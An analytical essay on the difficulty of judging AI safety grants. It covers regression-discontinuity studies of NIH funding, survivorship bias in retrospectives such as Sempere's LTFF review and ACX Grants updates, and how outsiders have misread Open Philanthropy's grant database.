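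The best evidence on what grants change comes from the NIH, which keeps records of the applications it rejects. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied successful and unsuccessful applications for the R01, the NIH's standard research grant, from 1980 to 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

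Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. These applicants should be very similar, because one slightly harsher reviewer could have changed which of them got funded. If applicants' later output jumps at the cutoff, the grant is probably the reason.

The NIH doesn't follow the line strictly, so some applicants below it get money and some above it don't. Researchers allow for this by dividing the jump in output by the jump in the chance of funding. If crossing the line raises the chance of a grant from 20% to 80% and raises output by 0.6 papers, the estimated effect of a grant is one paper.

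Jacob and Lefgren thought the effect was small because researchers who lost an NIH grant found money elsewhere. If they are right, we can learn little from their result about what NIH funding achieves as a whole, because they measured what happens when one applicant loses one grant while every other source of money stays in place.

The collapse of the Soviet Union let economists study the effect of a grant on scientists who had lost most of their other funding. In 1993 George Soros's foundation gave $500, about a year's salary, to scientists who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists close to that cutoff and found that the grants more than doubled their publications. An earlier draft, Ganguli (2011), reported that the money kept people in science, particularly outside Moscow, where there were fewer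 other grants and jobs.

The contrast with the NIH fits Jacob and Lefgren's explanation, though the two settings differed in many other ways. A Soviet scientist without a salary might have had to leave science to earn a living, while a rejected NIH applicant often still had a university post.

AI safety has probably moved towards the NIH's situation. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017, few other funders made grants in the field. By 2026, others had set up large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, as the LTFF noted when it announced its closure. An LTFF grant from 2018 may therefore have been harder to replace than one from 2025. However, the chance of replacement also depends on the number of people looking for money, which has grown too.

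### What the near misses did next

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 early-career scientists whose applications for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005 scored just above the funding line with 623 whose applications scored just below it. The two groups looked alike beforehand on all ten measures the study checked, including past publications and citations.

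The near misses and near winners who kept applying for or receiving NIH grants published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers.

The near misses also replaced much of the lost money by winning other grants from the same funder, the NIH. An R01 was worth $1.3 million on average, but over the first five years the near misses received only $270,000 less per person from the NIH than the near winners. In the next five years there was no significant difference.

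But the comparison leaves out the people who gave up. Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system. To test whether these departures could explain the near misses' better papers, they removed near winners with many papers but few hits until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still did better, which suggests that the setback itself may have improved some scientists' work.

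For a funder, the people who left matter as much as those who stayed. Suppose 90 of 100 near winners and 78 of 100 near misses stayed active, everyone who stayed wrote 20 papers, and those who left published nothing. At the hit rates above, the near winners would produce about 239 hits and the near misses about 251. The near misses' lead would be 21% per paper but only 5% for the whole group. Refusing grants could then end several careers while having almost no effect on the total number of hits.

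A more recent British comparison, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, used statistical weighting to make winners and losers comparable. It found no significant difference in their publications or citations, but the winners later brought in much more research income. Like matching, weighting can't adjust for unmeasured differences, so it is weaker than a comparison at a cutoff.

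### Could anyone do this for AI safety?

To run a regression discontinuity study, researchers need every applicant's score, the bar at the time of the decision and the names of people who fell just below it, so they can find out what those people did next. The LTFF has published its bar, but not individual scores or the names of rejected applicants. Manifund leaves unfunded proposals on its site with names attached, but its regrantors make their own choices, so there is no common bar.

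A funder could solve the privacy problem by sharing its files with researchers in confidence. Tham and colleagues worked with confidential tax records this way. But some funders have no suitable cutoff to share. For example, a founder whom Coefficient Giving's staff decided not to approach has no score. Even at the NIH, staff discretion can undermine regression discontinuity. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examined an NIH training award, concluded that the method doesn't fit many ways of funding science.

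Small samples are the other obstacle. Suppose the LTFF gave researchers access to its files, and they found 60 applicants just above its bar and 60 just below. Half of the funded projects succeed. Of the rejected projects, 60% find full replacement funding and succeed at the same rate, while the rest end, so 30% succeed overall. The expected difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 37 points. The study would probably show that the grants made some difference, but the chance that a rejected project finds replacement funding could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 94%.

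If the true chance of replacement were 90%, the difference in success rates would be only 5 points. The researchers would need about 1,560 applicants on each side of the bar to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The LTFF made a little over 820 grants in its history, and most of them weren't close to the bar. Even if the researchers used the UK AISI's whole first-round shortlist, they would have 60 funded projects and 41 rejected ones.

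These figures are also optimistic, because they treat the study as a simple comparison of two groups. Wang and colleagues had 1,184 applicants, ten times as many as in the LTFF example, and their main regression discontinuity results were only just significant, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.046. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the grant had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

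Such a study could still rule out extreme claims, for example that nearly all of a fund's marginal projects would have ended without its support. It wouldn't measure the effect of the fund's best grants, because those applicants scored far above the funding threshold.

### Asking grantees and watching funders leave

A funder can more easily ask its grantees what they would have done without the money, but experiments give reason to distrust the answers. The organisers of a national business plan competition in Nigeria selected winners at random and gave them about $50,000 each. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, McKenzie (2017) followed winners and losers for five years. The losers' results showed what the winners would have achieved, on average, without the prize.

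*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals* (McKenzie, 2016) reports what participants believed would have happened if winners had lost and losers had won. The winners overestimated how much the money had improved their chances of running a business and how much it had helped their firms grow. The participants' answers also didn't show which groups had benefited most, so a funder couldn't correct the answers by reducing them all by the same amount.

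An AI safety grantee who hopes for a renewal has a reason to exaggerate how much the grant mattered, since telling the funder "We would have done it anyway" could hurt their chances. Records from the time of the application are better evidence. Another funder's written offer would suggest that the project was likely to get money elsewhere, while rejections from five other funders would suggest that it wasn't.

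When a funder leaves a field, outsiders can see what happens to its grantees. FTX's collapse ended the Future Fund, which had awarded an estimated $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022. Good Ventures later stopped supporting some areas for reasons other than the quality of each project. Such exits are informative because the grantees lost their funding through no fault of their own, whereas a rejected project may have weaknesses that also put off other funders.

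A funder's exit differs from a single rejection, though, because it can change a grantee's chances of replacing the money. After FTX collapsed, many organisations needed money at once, so each had a worse chance of replacing its grant than if it alone had lost one. But a departing funder may improve those chances by helping its grantees. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended to other donors some of the organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

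## Why can retrospectives give a false picture of past grants?

A retrospective is a later account of how past grants turned out, written by the funder or by an outsider. Most retrospectives report only whether the projects met their goals, not what would have happened without the money. Even that is hard to establish for a whole list of grants, because some results are left out of the published account, and successes and failures are rarely left out at the same rate.

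### Four filters

A reviewer starts by choosing which grants to look at. Some of the grantees answer the reviewer's questions and some don't. Some projects left results that a stranger can find, while others left them in a private document or produced none. Finally, the reviewer or the funder decides which verdicts to publish. In this made-up example, the four filters turn a success rate of 40% into one of 70%:

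| Grants remaining | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| The reviewer looks at the grant | 32 | 40 | 44% |
| The grantee answers | 28 | 28 | 50% |
| A stranger can find the results | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| Someone publishes the verdict | 21 | 9 | 70% |

If every filter had removed the same share of successes as of failures, the success rate would have stayed at 40%, though based on fewer grants. The distortion from a filter depends on the share of successes that get through it divided by the share of failures that do. At the first filter these shares are 80% and 67%, a ratio of 1.2. The later ratios are 1.25, 1.2 and about 1.94. The four ratios multiply to 3.5, which raises the odds of success from 40:60 to 21:9. Several mild filters can together cause a large error. When successes are harder to see than failures, the ratio is below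 1 and the odds fall.

### How closed funds distort average returns

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Economists have measured it in mutual funds. Fund companies tend to close a fund or merge it into another after poor returns, so a database of the funds still open leaves out many of the worst performers.

*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared, and used merger terms to calculate the returns of funds that merged. Looking only at the survivors overstated performance by about 0.9 percentage points a year, though the figure depended on how performance was measured. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997), a draft of a later study, gave the range of the 1996 paper's estimates as zero to two points.

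The published version of that study, from 2002, had more authors and shows where the bias comes from. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, covered 2,071 American stock funds that operated between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 of them (35%) had disappeared, and those had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year. The bias in a simple average is:

bias = share missing × (average of the visible − average of the missing)

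If each fund counts once, these figures give 0.35 × 4, or 1.4 points a year. The result is closer to 1 point if researchers average all the funds year by year, so that a fund stops counting when it closes.

The bias also grew with the length of the sample, from 0.07 points a year in one-year samples to about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Carhart and colleagues explained that funds usually close after several bad years rather than one. Reviewers of old grants may face a similar problem, because more of the failed projects will have had time to disappear. But if they review grants too early, many projects won't have results yet.

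The problem also appears in more recent data. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, an analysis by the investment company Dimensional of funds from 1991 to 2020, found that leaving out funds that no longer existed raised the median fund's measured performance by 0.60 points a year.

Closures can also make managers look worse than they are. Bad luck can close a competent manager's fund, and its record then ends at a low point, before better luck could even things out. The CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals, summarised research that put this "reverse survivorship bias" at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points a year. An AI safety project that lost its funding after one unlucky year would leave the same kind of record.

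Grants are harder to study than mutual funds because they have no equivalent of a monthly return. Carhart recovered the returns of many dead funds from old magazines and newspapers but found none for 53 others. An independent researcher who gave up after six months may have left much less evidence.

### Sempere's review of the LTFF

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what had become of the grants in the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each one on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He wanted a quick evaluation that would capture most of the value of a thorough one, so he mostly didn't contact the grantees. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly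 valuable.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He set aside five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did as well as expected or better. If the six grants with very little information all succeeded too, the rate would be 74% (17 of 23). The true rate is between these two figures if Sempere's other verdicts are right. Including the five grants he set aside widens the range to between 39% (11 of 28) and 79% (22 of 28).

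The ranges are even wider for money, because the grants with very little information were larger. They averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, and made up 26% of the grants but 36% of the money. Successful projects received between 41% and 76% of the money in the 23 grants, or between 33% and 81% if the other five are included.

Dropping the six unknowns gives a success rate of 11 of 17, or 65%, which assumes that about four of the six succeeded. Sempere initially tended to take a lack of information as a sign of failure. But when he followed up some of the grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. Counting every project without information as a failure would therefore have made the LTFF look worse than it was. He didn't say how many grants this applied to, so we can't tell how much it narrows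 the range.

Sempere described the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate", although his table gives at least 48%. His figure is closer to the lower limits for all 28 grants, which count every unknown as a failure.

Missing information may also have affected his conclusions about choosing grantees. He found that grantees with experience in the work they proposed had done significantly better. This is plausible, but experienced people also tend to have websites, publications and colleagues who write about them, so a quick search is more likely to find their successes. He also told a reader that researchers who did badly seemed to have had vaguer plans, then added that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed.

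The same method would work less well on the LTFF's later grants. In the period that Bergal and colleagues covered, 52 grantees asked that their grants not be reported publicly, so a reviewer would have no names to search for. The results of those grants would stay unknown even if the reviewer learned the outcome of every other grant.

### Why Sempere kept most of his verdicts private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant and showed them to some of the LTFF's managers, a few of whom found them useful. He decided not to publish them because grantees might find a public review unfair or stressful, and a researcher who had produced nothing might feel worse or lose people's respect. He thought most of them had taken risky bets that were worth taking, even though some failed. His assessments were also fairly speculative, and a mistake could do a lot of harm to the grantee.

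These are good reasons, particularly since many of the grantees were individuals. But as a result, readers can't check his table or learn from the failures. Sempere recognised this drawback and asked EA Forum readers what they thought of the trade-off.

Sempere did publish two assessments as examples, and both were favourable. One covered Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and whose results were public and fairly uncontroversial. The other covered Vyacheslav Matyuhin, whom Sempere asked for permission. Anyone who judged the LTFF by these two examples would see a success rate of 100%. This can happen unintentionally, because a reviewer who tries not to embarrass people will find it easier to publish good news.

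Miles had received $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected. He pointed out that its value depended mainly on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or had some broader effect on society, but he had no measure of these effects.

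Matyuhin had received $50,000 for Kocherga, a Moscow community hub for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Sempere couldn't easily assess Kocherga's Russian-language website, so he relied mostly on Matyuhin's own account. Matyuhin said the grant had kept the hub running until 2020, when it became financially independent. It had since moved online, where it held 8 to 12 events a week with about 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected.

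Matyuhin may have been entirely accurate. Someone who read Russian could have checked the events, but the claim that the hub would have closed without the grant was harder to check, and even honest people are often wrong about what would have happened otherwise. Kocherga's survival is also weak evidence of its usefulness, and Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier. If this one verdict were wrong, the lower limit for the 23 grants would fall from 48% to 43%.

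### The LTFF's accounts of its own grants

Funders know more about their grants than outsiders do, but they also choose which ones to describe. In their 2024 payout report, Zhang and colleagues described seven grants in detail, worth $360,085 in total. They picked grants that they found interesting and that covered a fairly wide range of the LTFF's work, and they hoped to help donors decide whether to give. Zhang wrote the descriptions, and the fund manager who had investigated each grant reviewed its description.

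Some of the results are easy to confirm. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for computing power to test whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. He published a paper and a benchmark, and found that the models didn't naturally do so. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. He reported several new publications and offers from four of the six PhD programmes he had applied to. He graduated early enough to leave some of the money unspent.

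Other results depend on expert judgement. According to the description of Logan Smith's $40,000 grant, independent researchers did important work on sparse autoencoders, a way of breaking down a neural network's internal activity into interpretable parts. Zhang thought that this work, together with similar research at the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field who saw a draft strongly disagreed, considering Anthropic's work much more valuable than the independent researchers' work. Zhang included the objection and said he lacked the expertise to settle it. Both of them could see the papers, so a complete list of outputs wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

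The descriptions include some unfavorable details. For example, Zhang noted that Miles, who had received another $121,575, had gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one. But for some grants, such as $40,000 to turn finished research into a conference paper, the report gives only the reasons for funding, not the result.

The seven descriptions are good evidence of how the managers thought, and they show that the LTFF paid for at least some work that people used or published. They are almost useless for estimating a success rate, because the LTFF paid 141 grants in that period. Even if all seven had succeeded, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Miles appears in both this report and Sempere's review, so a reader may remember two encouraging accounts and forget that they are about the same YouTube channel.

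When EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure in 2026, it wrote that "many great orgs, projects, and people" had received their first cheque from the fund. It didn't name them or say how many. Without the names, outsiders can't check the dates of other funders' public grants to see whether the LTFF came first.

Even a confirmed list would not show how often the LTFF's first grants led to great organisations, which is what most donors want to know. Suppose that the field has 50 great organisations and that 20 of them got their first money from the LTFF. The LTFF would then have helped to start 40% of the field's great organisations, but if it had made 400 first grants in all, only 5% of those grants would have led to one. EA Funds' statement starts from the successes, so it leaves out grantees who received no funding after their first grant. It also doesn't show whether the successful organisations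 would have started without the LTFF. EA Funds had a reason to emphasise the successes, because it was raising money for the LTFF's successor in the same announcement.

### Following up every grant

Scott Alexander has published a much fuller record for ACX Grants, his small programme for science, policy, animal welfare and some AI safety. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025, has an entry for each of 73 grants. Alexander marked 17 of them (23%) as having no update or response from the grantee. Of these, 13 were among the 40 grants from his first round, announced in late 2021, and 4 were among the 33 from his second, in early 2024.

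Many grantees told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder, so silence wasn't a reliable sign of failure. He found recent public information about ten of the 17. One had apparently started a PhD, and another was running an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. The Good Science Project, which works on reforming government research funding, had influenced Congress, and Alexander counted it among his most impressive grantees. But he found no trace of two projects from the second round, and he thought a group making open-source vaccines had mostly fizzled out.

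Asking grantees first and then searching for the ones who didn't reply left seven of the 73 grants (about 10%) with no recent information. Sempere's search alone left 26% of a very different group of grants with none, so this isn't a fair test of the methods, but each method clearly finds things that the other misses.

Grantees may reply more readily when money depends on it. After the follow-up, Alexander ran a third round of grants. When he published Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), 40 of that round's 42 winners had confirmed that they still wanted their grants. A funder could therefore hold back a small final payment until it received a report.

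A high response rate doesn't make the answers accurate. In 2022, Alexander asked the first round's grantees to rate their progress out of 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". The average was 6.5, and the open-source vaccine group gave itself a 6. Astral Codex Ten offered three explanations: the grantees had underestimated their chances when they applied, they were exaggerating their progress, or things had gone better than expected, perhaps because FTX's Future Fund had given several of them much larger grants. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

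It can also be unclear what counts as success. One grant supported a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The campaign lost, but a rival reform that the city council had put forward to compete with it unexpectedly passed. Alexander didn't know whether to call the grant a success.

He was most impressed by the lobbying organisations he funded, but suspected that lobbyists might just be better than scientists at sounding successful. The same doubt applies to his lesson that people who wrote good applications usually turned out to be worth funding, because people who write well probably write better progress reports too.

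Open Philanthropy tried to reduce this kind of bias by asking its staff to make predictions before each grant, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to score. Of those, staff had marked 382 as true, 361 as false and 115 as "not assessed", and the other 487 were overdue.

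Staff write the predictions in advance, so they can't later claim to have expected less. But the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and might have scored it generously. Many of the overdue predictions belonged to active grants and were waiting for a decision on renewal, so they weren't a random sample.

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217 on the 743 predictions marked true or false, somewhat better than always saying 50%. If the 487 overdue predictions had averaged 0.30, the overall score would have been 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Nothing suggests that they were this bad, but we can't rule it out from the published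 figures.

The predictions also covered everything Open Philanthropy funded, including animal welfare and global health, and many were about things like hiring or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. They show how well the funder's staff understood their grantees, but not how much good the grants did.

### When a few grants matter most

Some funders practise hits-based giving, which means they expect most of their grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. EA Funds expects this pattern from the Transformative AI Fund, where the "occasional home run" is supposed to make up for everything else. According to Zhang and colleagues, the LTFF leaned towards funding a project if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it thought such projects were more likely to become hits than ones that everyone mildly liked.

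Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough to have a large effect on the total. A power law is one example. In a power law where the best 20% of grants produce 80% of the total value, the best 1% produce about half of the total. For a fund that made 820 grants, the best 1% would be about eight grants.

A missing result can matter far more to an estimate of the average good done per grant than to a success rate. Suppose a funder made 20 grants of $50,000 each. One was worth 100 units of good, four were worth 5 units each and the other 15 achieved nothing. The total is 120 units, or 6 per grant. If giving the same money to an established charity would have achieved 3 units per grant, the funder did twice as well.

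| Grants in the retrospective | Success rate | Average value per grant |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 25% | 6 units |
| All except the hit | 21% | 1.1 units |
| The hit and two smaller successes | 100% | 36.7 units |

Leaving out one grant barely changes the success rate, but it cuts the average value by more than 80% and makes the funder look much worse than the established charity. Showcasing that grant makes the funder look twelve times as good as the charity.

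Random sampling doesn't fully solve the problem. A reviewer who picked five of the 20 grants at random would have a 75% chance of missing the hit, and the funder would look worse than the charity in most of those cases. If the sample included the hit, the average would be at least 20 units. The results would be right on average over many reviews, but any single review would be badly wrong.

Worst-case bounds don't help much in estimating value either. An unknown grant can add at most one success to the count, but there is no obvious limit to how much good it could have done. Any of the 11 grants Sempere didn't judge could have been worth more than all the others combined. So could any of the six he rated more successful than expected, since that category could include anything from a pleasant surprise to a huge success.

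This makes it hard to say whether his results were good. Sempere found them a little disappointing, but thought they might mean the LTFF was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that the LTFF had too many successes and wasn't taking enough risk. Another left out the unknowns, saw about as many good surprises as bad ones, and concluded that the LTFF had known what to expect. The table is compatible with all three views because it doesn't show how valuable the best grant was.

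Alexander ran into the same difficulty when he tried to value ACX Grants, which had cost about $3 million. He estimated that startups from the programme were worth about $50 million, so an early investor with 5% of each would have had $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be startups, so if the charitable grants had done equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. But much of the $50 million came from one company. If that company accounted for half of it, leaving it out would halve the investor's $2.5 million and also the $10 million for the charitable grants, even though those projects had nothing to do with the company. Alexander treated the calculation only as a sanity check.

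A mistake about whether the biggest grant did good or harm would be even worse. Some grantmakers told Alexander they feared that a lobbying organisation that seemed excellent was doing net harm by drawing attention away from better groups. If the hit in the 20-grant example had done 100 units of harm instead of good, the total would be −80 rather than 120, but the success rate would still be 20%.

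The Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports will include impact assessments as well as representative write-ups. If one grant in 100 turns out to be a hit, ten write-ups chosen at random would leave it out 90% of the time. Readers would get a fair picture of an ordinary grant, but not of what the fund achieved as a whole. The first report will also come out before most results are known.

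## How have outsiders misread grant databases as statements of priorities?

Grant totals for different kinds of AI safety research depend on a foundation's priorities, but also on who applied, what the donors would allow, how many staff the foundation had and how it records a grant. A foundation that gives $20 million to one kind and $2 million to another therefore doesn't necessarily think the first matters far more. Several analysts have overlooked some of these factors and reached conclusions that funders' staff then disputed in public, though some had noticed something real.

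### What changes spending besides priorities

A funder can only support projects that exist and that its staff have time to examine. A grantmaker setting up a new technical safety team at Open Philanthropy wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the organization's technical giving, partly because it struggled to hire people with the right skills. When staff looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready for funding. Someone who saw only the total spent on technical grants might have concluded that Open Philanthropy thought little of technical research, even though it was hiring people to fund more of it.

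Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main limit on its work. In 2026 it shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If each grant takes half as much staff time, the same team can make twice as many, so spending can double without any change in the team's priorities.

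An open call can make a subject look dominant for a year. Suppose a funder gives $10 million a year to general safety research and one year also runs a single $20 million call for tests of AI systems. Tests will make up two-thirds of its spending that year and perhaps none the next.

Grants that last several years have a similar effect. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A chart that counts both grants in full when the funder commits the money will show about $138 million for 2026 and nothing for 2027. If the chart spreads each grant evenly over its term, it will show about $58 million in each of the first two years.

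Donors can also rule out areas that interest the staff. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas, which had received less than 5% of its annual giving, and not to enter new ones for the time being. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to such work. If grants for it then appear in the database, a reader might assume that the staff became interested around the time of the first grant, when they had been interested for more than a year.

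The funder's programme labels determine which total a grant counts toward, and publication lag determines when it is counted. Both caused problems in the best-known attempt to infer Open Philanthropy's technical priorities from its grant database.

### Barnes's count of technical safety grants

In October 2024 Thomas Barnes published a count of the technical AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had listed for that year. The grants totaled $28 million, and 68% of the money was for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. That left about $9 million for other work, such as interpretability and research on making systems follow human intentions. Barnes projected that spending on this other work would be 82.6% lower in 2024 than in 2022.

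Open Philanthropy's grant database may have made it seem less interested in most technical research than it was. Max Nadeau, who worked on technical safety grants there, agreed with much of an outside analysis of the database but said that the database did not yet include all the grants Open Philanthropy had approved. He also explained that evaluations had a large share because of an open call on that subject. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy put fieldbuilding, such as training new researchers, under a different programme.

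The unlisted grants could have made the fall much smaller. Barnes projected that the 2024 remainder would be 17.4% of its 2022 level, so the missing grants would have had to be worth almost five times his projection to cancel the fall. If they had doubled the projected amount, the fall would still have been about 65%. He also compared 2024 with only one earlier year, and a few large multi-year grants in 2022 would have made almost any later year look low.

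The finding about evaluations' share was easier to overturn. If the database was missing $20 million of technical grants and none of them were for evaluations, the true share would have been about 40%. The share could still reflect priorities if Nadeau's explanation is right, because Open Philanthropy chose to run a call for proposals on evaluations and presumably thought the subject important. But proposals from a call tend to arrive and be decided on together, so that year's figures exaggerate the subject's share of the funder's long-term spending.

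In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, six times what Barnes had counted. Part of the $140 million gap was for security and fieldbuilding, which Barnes wasn't trying to count, so he did not miss $140 million of technical research. The gap could also include grants that Open Philanthropy approved in the last months of the year, grants it had approved earlier but not yet listed, and grants it withheld.

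Coefficient Giving did not divide the $168 million between the three kinds of work. If security and fieldbuilding received $110 million, technical research received $58 million, about twice Barnes's figure. If they received $130 million, technical research received $38 million. The total shows that $28 million is the wrong figure for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024, but it doesn't settle whether funding for technical research other than evaluations had declined. Settling that would require figures for 2022 and 2024 that cover the same kinds of work and count grants in the same way.

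### How tallies lose their caveats

Barnes's figure is one of several totals in circulation. In an overview of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. He also plotted spending by year and explained why it varied so much. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy made a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. That grant alone was almost as large as the average annual growth he found in total spending, which was $13 million.

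He also took care not to count money twice, subtracting Open Philanthropy's payments to the LTFF, and he warned that his chart mostly left out companies, universities, individual donors and smaller funds. His estimates for universities ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, and he chose about $1 million as a cautious best guess. In January 2025 he updated the overview with "all available data from 2024". Grants can take months to appear, so the bar for 2024 was almost certainly too short, but someone who copies the chart into a presentation will probably leave out the caveat that it shows only the data available at the time.

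A reader who collects totals from different places can get almost any trend:

| Period | Total | What it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database | McAleese |
| 2024, to October | $28 million | Technical safety grants listed so far | Barnes |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
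| 2025 | $351 million | The same three kinds of work | Coefficient Giving |

Only the last two rows can be compared with each other. The first row covers different work from the second and third, so it is wrong to conclude that spending fell by 39% from the first row to the second or almost quadrupled from the first to the third.

A single web page can present a rough estimate and then treat it as fact. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025. A former staff member then estimated what share of AI safety funding went to direct political advocacy. The public grants he looked at suggested less than 2%, but he thought the true share was almost certainly higher, because funders don't report all their political grants and he had no figures for individual donors. He was 90% confident that it was between 1% and 15%, and someone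 familiar with AI safety funding gave him a best guess of 2.5%.

He applied the 2.5% to a total of $800 million a year, which gave $20 million for advocacy. But he thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Multiplying the lowest share by the lowest total gives $4 million, and using the highest of each gives $300 million.

He put all of this in an appendix. In the main text, he wrote simply that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and in the conclusion he called this a mistake. A commenter then called the amount shockingly little "if the 2% figure is correct" and speculated about the funders' motives. The former staff member pointed out that the real figure might be larger.

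Accurate notes can still be hard to use once someone has copied them. In *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors*, a forum user quoted short notes on which advocacy groups were looking for money. (501(c)(4) groups are social welfare organisations, which can lobby more freely than charities.) The user found it hard to tell at a glance which groups needed money most or were best at advocacy. Most groups are "actively looking for funding" most of the time, so the phrase doesn't help donors much.

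### Did Open Philanthropy avoid right-of-centre policy work?

In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct misconceptions about what it funded and why. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities it came across, for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had seen or heard about those reasons were wrong. Very often, he wrote, his colleagues thought a project was good but believed another funder was better placed to support it, or were concentrating on other things that quarter.

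He also warned against inferring too much from a grant. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI posed catastrophic risks. Its AI policy grantees often argued for different policies, and sometimes for nearly opposite ones. An outsider who took one grantee's proposals as Open Philanthropy's view could easily find another grantee who opposed them.

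Muehlhauser thought that people in the policy media made a different mistake, which was that they tended to discuss Open Philanthropy's AI grants although it had given far more to global health and development. McAleese's figures put the AI work at about $336 million, or 12%, of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given. That proportion is now out of date, because Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 alone.

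Muehlhauser knew more than outsiders about why his team had turned projects down. But he didn't say which guesses he had in mind or how many he had checked, and he was defending his employer. Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager, replied that most of the criticisms were probably accurate if people understood them as being about what Good Ventures would pay for. For years Good Ventures had accepted almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so people said "Open Philanthropy is funding this" without separating the two. Habryka suggested dropping the phrase, and Muehlhauser agreed. (The two also disagreed about how much credit Open Philanthropy deserved for other donors' grants.)

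The most specific criticism was about politics. Habryka had written earlier that, as far as he could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. One forum user gave a language model the spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, asked it about this claim and concluded that there were no counterexamples, "or at least none that are publicly available".

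The search would probably have found few examples even if right-of-centre groups were getting plenty of money. Open Philanthropy could withhold sensitive political grants, and a conservative group might well want privacy if it took money from a funder seen as left-wing. Many titles in the database, such as "General Support", don't indicate a group's politics. And if Open Philanthropy sent such projects to other donors, as Muehlhauser said it regularly did, the grants might never have reached its database.

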